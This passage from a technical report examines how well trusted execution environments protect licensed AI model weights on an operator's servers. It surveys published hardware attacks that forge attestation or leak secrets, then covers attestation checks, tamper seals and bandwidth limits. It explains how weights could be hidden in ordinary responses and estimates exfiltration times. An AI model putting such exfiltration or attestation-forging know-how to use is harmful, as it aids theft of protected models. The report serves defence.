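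AMD published a security brief on the first stage of the attack in May 2026. It took no action on the second stage, which recovers the secret. An AMD expert reasoned that the second stage depends on the first, which uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This is little help to a model owner, because an operator could carry out both stages, and AMD designed the versioned keys to protect newer firmware from flaws in older versions. The original flaw is also in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture.

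The practical remedy is for the key service to reject Milan processors. Hess and colleagues advised Meta in 2025 to accept only Genoa processors, the next generation, or later ones, because researchers had published cheap physical attacks on Milan and its predecessor. An operator with Milan servers would have to replace them.

### Forged attestation on Intel processors

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, using physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and that a forged statement with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest trust status.

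Chuang and colleagues then ran a language-model interface without TEE protection and passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation using evidence from a protected GPU in another computer. The processor's signature over the GPU's report would normally expose the substitution, but not if an attacker can forge that signature.

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) added fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 to the list of affected products. Intel maintained that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. It has also indicated that a microcode update cannot change how these processors encrypt memory, so Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last for the foreseeable future.

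Their AMD results were narrower. On a current Zen 5 processor, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not report extracting the chip's attestation key. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

### Side channels on a shared processor

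A confidential virtual machine shares its processor with host software, which can observe some effects of the computation. Shen and Qin's survey covers a 2025 attack in which a malicious host recovered cryptographic secrets from SEV-SNP virtual machines by reading performance counters. AMD has since added a feature that virtualises these counters, so the host no longer has the same view of the guest's activity.

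Other researchers have built general tools for measuring such leaks. AMD's bulletin *SNPeek* covers a toolkit for SEV-SNP, and its bulletin *TDXRay* covers a framework that traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. In both, AMD describes the techniques as known, documented and outside its threat model, and recommends constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secret values.

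These results are a greater threat to keys than to weights. A large model reads its weights in much the same order whatever their values, so a record of memory accesses probably reveals more about the model's structure or the user's prompt than about the weights. Hess and colleagues found at WhatsApp that splitting text into tokens might leak messages through the processor's cache. Cryptographic code is a better target for someone who wants the weights, since the data key is only 32 bytes. An owner should therefore first examine the code that handles the key.

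### Patterns in encrypted memory

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can tell when a value recurs without knowing what it is. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this weakness, but that Intel gave up the protection to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

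A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through patterns in ciphertext. The entry does not give the size of the network, which matters a great deal. At 8 bits per weight, each 16-byte block of encrypted memory holds 16 weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible contents, far too many to list and compare. Intel says the TEE.fail method applies to low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values. The equipment used in TEE.fail also observed only one memory channel, on servers with at least 16.

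A small network gives an attacker fewer values to work out and may run entirely on the processor, whereas a frontier-scale model is in GPU memory nearly all the time. None of these results recovered a frontier-scale model directly from protected memory, but this offers limited reassurance because a stolen attestation key would let the operator decrypt the whole model without reading any of it from the TEE.

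AMD's main defence against attacks on ciphertext is Ciphertext Hiding, a Zen 5 feature that shows the host masked data when it reads a guest's encrypted memory. Hess and colleagues found that phones running WhatsApp did not check whether a virtual machine required this feature, so the owner of licensed weights should add that check to its key service. Chuang and colleagues got round the feature through the connection between the processor and its memory, which it doesn't protect.

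### Leakage through permitted outputs

A TEE has to release responses, and memory encryption does not affect what they contain. If a flaw let someone alter the program, the altered program could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. At one kilobyte per response and one byte per parameter, extracting a 10-million-parameter network would take 10,000 responses. A trillion-parameter model would take 100 days on a service that sends 10 million responses a day.

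An operator could also use distillation, which means training another model on the licensed model's responses. This produces an imitation rather than the original weights. The risk is similar when the owner serves the model from its own machines. Usage limits inside the TEE can slow distillation. Gomes lists watermarking and fingerprinting among the defences, but these mainly help an owner identify a copy after it is made. Chipmakers have no fix, because the hardware is working correctly when it outputs what the approved program releases.

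### Why the owner of the building matters

A trusted execution environment (TEE) separates the organisation that runs the chip from the manufacturer that secures it and the customer who controls the data, as Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. An ordinary cloud customer can rely on the cloud company's locks and guards, but the owner of licensed weights can't rely on the operator's, because the operator is the party the owner wants to keep away from the weights.

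Chuang and colleagues describe the same mismatch in blockchain networks. Chipmakers design server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide physical security, but these networks use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) contrasts the protection TEEs offer against a fully compromised operating system with how easily cheap physical attacks defeat them.

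GPUs have similar exclusions. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, lists opening the chip package and probing its memory as out of scope. Data in the GPU's protected memory is in plaintext because the processor cores have to use it. That memory is much harder to reach than a module in a motherboard slot, and the GPU result in *TEE.fail* came from forged evidence, not from reading GPU memory. The unencrypted links between Hopper GPUs are more exposed than the memory.

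"Out of scope" means that the manufacturer does not promise protection, though it may still release a fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates released in December 2025 as an extra precaution against a physical attack that could run code on AMD's security processor. AMD also issued firmware for one form of memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory (*Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*). But AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says no mitigation will follow for another aliasing attack, which required access to the motherboard, so an owner cannot count on a fix.

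Vendors are more likely to fix flaws that an administrator can exploit through software. AMD released updates for a fault that let a local administrator load malicious microcode, and rated the fault 7.2 out of 10 for severity. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* covers a flaw in some Zen 5 products, rated 5.9, for which updates have been released or are planned. In a licensed deployment, though, the operator installs the updates, and an operator who wants the weights has a reason not to. The key service therefore has to check that the updates are installed.

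### Checking the patch level against the certificate

An AMD attestation includes the firmware's patch level, but the firmware itself supplies that number. If compromised firmware at level 3 reports level 9, a key service that requires at least level 8 and checks only the attestation will accept it.

AMD also issues a certificate for each signing key containing that key's patch level. Because of the hash chain, firmware at level 3 cannot produce the signing key for level 9. The key service can therefore compare the level in the certificate with the level in the attestation and reject the attestation if they differ.

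Phones running WhatsApp did not make this comparison. Hess and colleagues rated the omission high in severity (TOB-WAPI-8) and recommended the same check for connections between Meta's servers. Trail of Bits later wrote that Meta now validates the level against AMD's certificate and that the app contains the minimum levels it will accept. The reviewers marked the finding as resolved.

The certificate check fails on a Milan chip whose root secret has leaked, because the attacker can produce the key for any level. The check alone is also not enough for flaws whose fixes are reported separately in the attestation. AMD lists a status bit for its December 2025 updates, and another field shows whether the machine has completed its check for memory aliasing. Hess and colleagues found that neither WhatsApp's phones nor its virtual machines verified the aliasing field.

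Strict minimum firmware levels can shut out an honest operator. AMD's fixes reach customers through server manufacturers, so an operator may have to wait for a suitable update after AMD announces a flaw. An owner could allow two weeks to fix a minor flaw and no time for one that exposes attestation keys. The licence should say which deadline applies to which flaws, because allowing no time could stop the service on the day of the announcement.

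### Approving individually known machines

At the time of the audit, phones running WhatsApp accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD processor that met their other requirements. Hess and colleagues rated this flaw high severity (TOB-WAPI-10). Signing keys from compromised processors were publicly available, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips that were valid for seven years. An insider could have used a key from a chip Meta had never owned to impersonate WhatsApp's service.

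The reviewers recommended a list of approved chips, identified by the serial number in AMD's certificate. They warned against relying on the chip number in the attestation, because compromised firmware might falsify it. Meta judged its external log of authorised hosts sufficient protection for now and plans to add cryptographic proof of each host's identity. The reviewers marked the finding as partially resolved.

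This approach suits a licensed deployment because the owner can know every machine in advance. Forty servers with two processors each would need only 80 entries. The key service would then reject a forged attestation signed with a key from any other chip, including one the operator had bought second-hand. However, a replacement processor cannot open the weights until the owner approves it, so the owner may need someone on call for weekend failures.

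Cloud companies can also use an AMD signing key that many machines share. Hess and colleagues advised against this because one compromised machine could reveal the key for all of them and would never appear in the log of approved hosts. For a similar reason, an owner who keeps a list of chips should require a key unique to each chip.

Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain deployments are adopting lists of approved processors or checks that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. For a licence, a location check is useful only if the facility belongs to someone the weights' owner trusts. If the check shows that the server is in the operator's own building, it confirms that the operator has physical access to it.

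### Custody and tamper evidence

An approved chip is still in the operator's hands, so the owner also needs evidence that nobody has opened the server. Hess and colleagues set out the following measures for Meta:

- Security staff and outside reviewers inspect new hardware on arrival, and security staff watch its installation.
- They lock each server in an enclosure and apply numbered seals, with the numbers known only to security staff.
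- Each approved server receives a certificate tied to its processor's serial number. The matching private key exists only in memory.
- A switch cuts the power if anyone opens the enclosure, which destroys that private key. The server cannot rejoin the service until staff have investigated.
- Server certificates last about 24 hours and connection certificates about one hour, so a stolen key soon becomes useless.

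Meta can assign these jobs to its own staff. Under a licence, the owner or an independent inspector would have to do them, because an operator could replace a seal that its own employees had applied. The inspection on arrival also matters because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, someone could tamper with hardware before it reaches the data centre.

Seals reveal an intrusion only when somebody looks at them. If the inspector visits once a month and the attack takes 15 minutes, the weights could be gone for weeks before anyone notices. The power switch responds immediately and clears the weights from memory, but an operator with enough time and a spare enclosure could study how to defeat it. Cameras that the owner monitors would make an attack riskier, but many banks and ministries would refuse to have them in a server room.

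These measures also slow ordinary repairs. Replacing a failed memory module means opening the enclosure, which shuts down the server and requires an inspector to approve it again. An operator would probably need spare servers that are already sealed and approved.

### Limits on outgoing data

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that today's largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is 8 trillion bits. Transferring it at 100 megabits a second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

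| What leaves | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 1 TB | About 22 hours | About 93 days |
| Network with 10 million parameters | 10 MB | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Data key | 32 bytes | Under 3 microseconds | About a quarter of a millisecond |

A low limit on outgoing data gives defenders time to notice an intruder who is copying a large model over the internet, but it can also block legitimate traffic. For example, 10 million responses a day averaging 3,000 characters need about 2.8 megabits a second, so a limit of 1 megabit a second would block most of them. The owner could set a separate limit for each route out of the TEE, with a higher one for screened responses and a very low one for logs.

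Network limits don't stop an operator who can enter the building. It can copy the plaintext weights to a 1-terabyte drive and carry the drive out, or run the copy on another server in the same room without sending anything out. An operator that has obtained the data key already has everything else it needs, and the key is only 32 bytes, too small for any useful limit to block. Network limits therefore mainly defend against remote intruders, and they must not be enforced only by the operator's own network equipment.

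### RAND's two highest security levels

The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, RAND's report strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels when it is available, with three requirements:

1. The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
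2. A key that the TEE generates and stores confidentially encrypts the weights.
3. The parties specify the TEE's code in advance, audit it and sign it. The audit confirms that the code does not leak the weights and uses them only as the AI workload requires.

For SL5, RAND also recommends that the owner have experts search for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights, including the confidential-computing hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that an owner may want to isolate such a model from the start of its training, so not even the owner's staff can read the weights directly.

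The third requirement takes careful engineering, and an owner can extend the same audit to the safeguards. The first is much harder to meet with the processors now on sale. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks like those in *TEE.fail* from the threats their processors are meant to stop, so an ordinary server in the operator's building does not meet the first requirement. Locked enclosures and outside inspectors can reduce the risk, but an owner whose model needs SL4 would have to show that these measures can withstand an operator with private access to the room.
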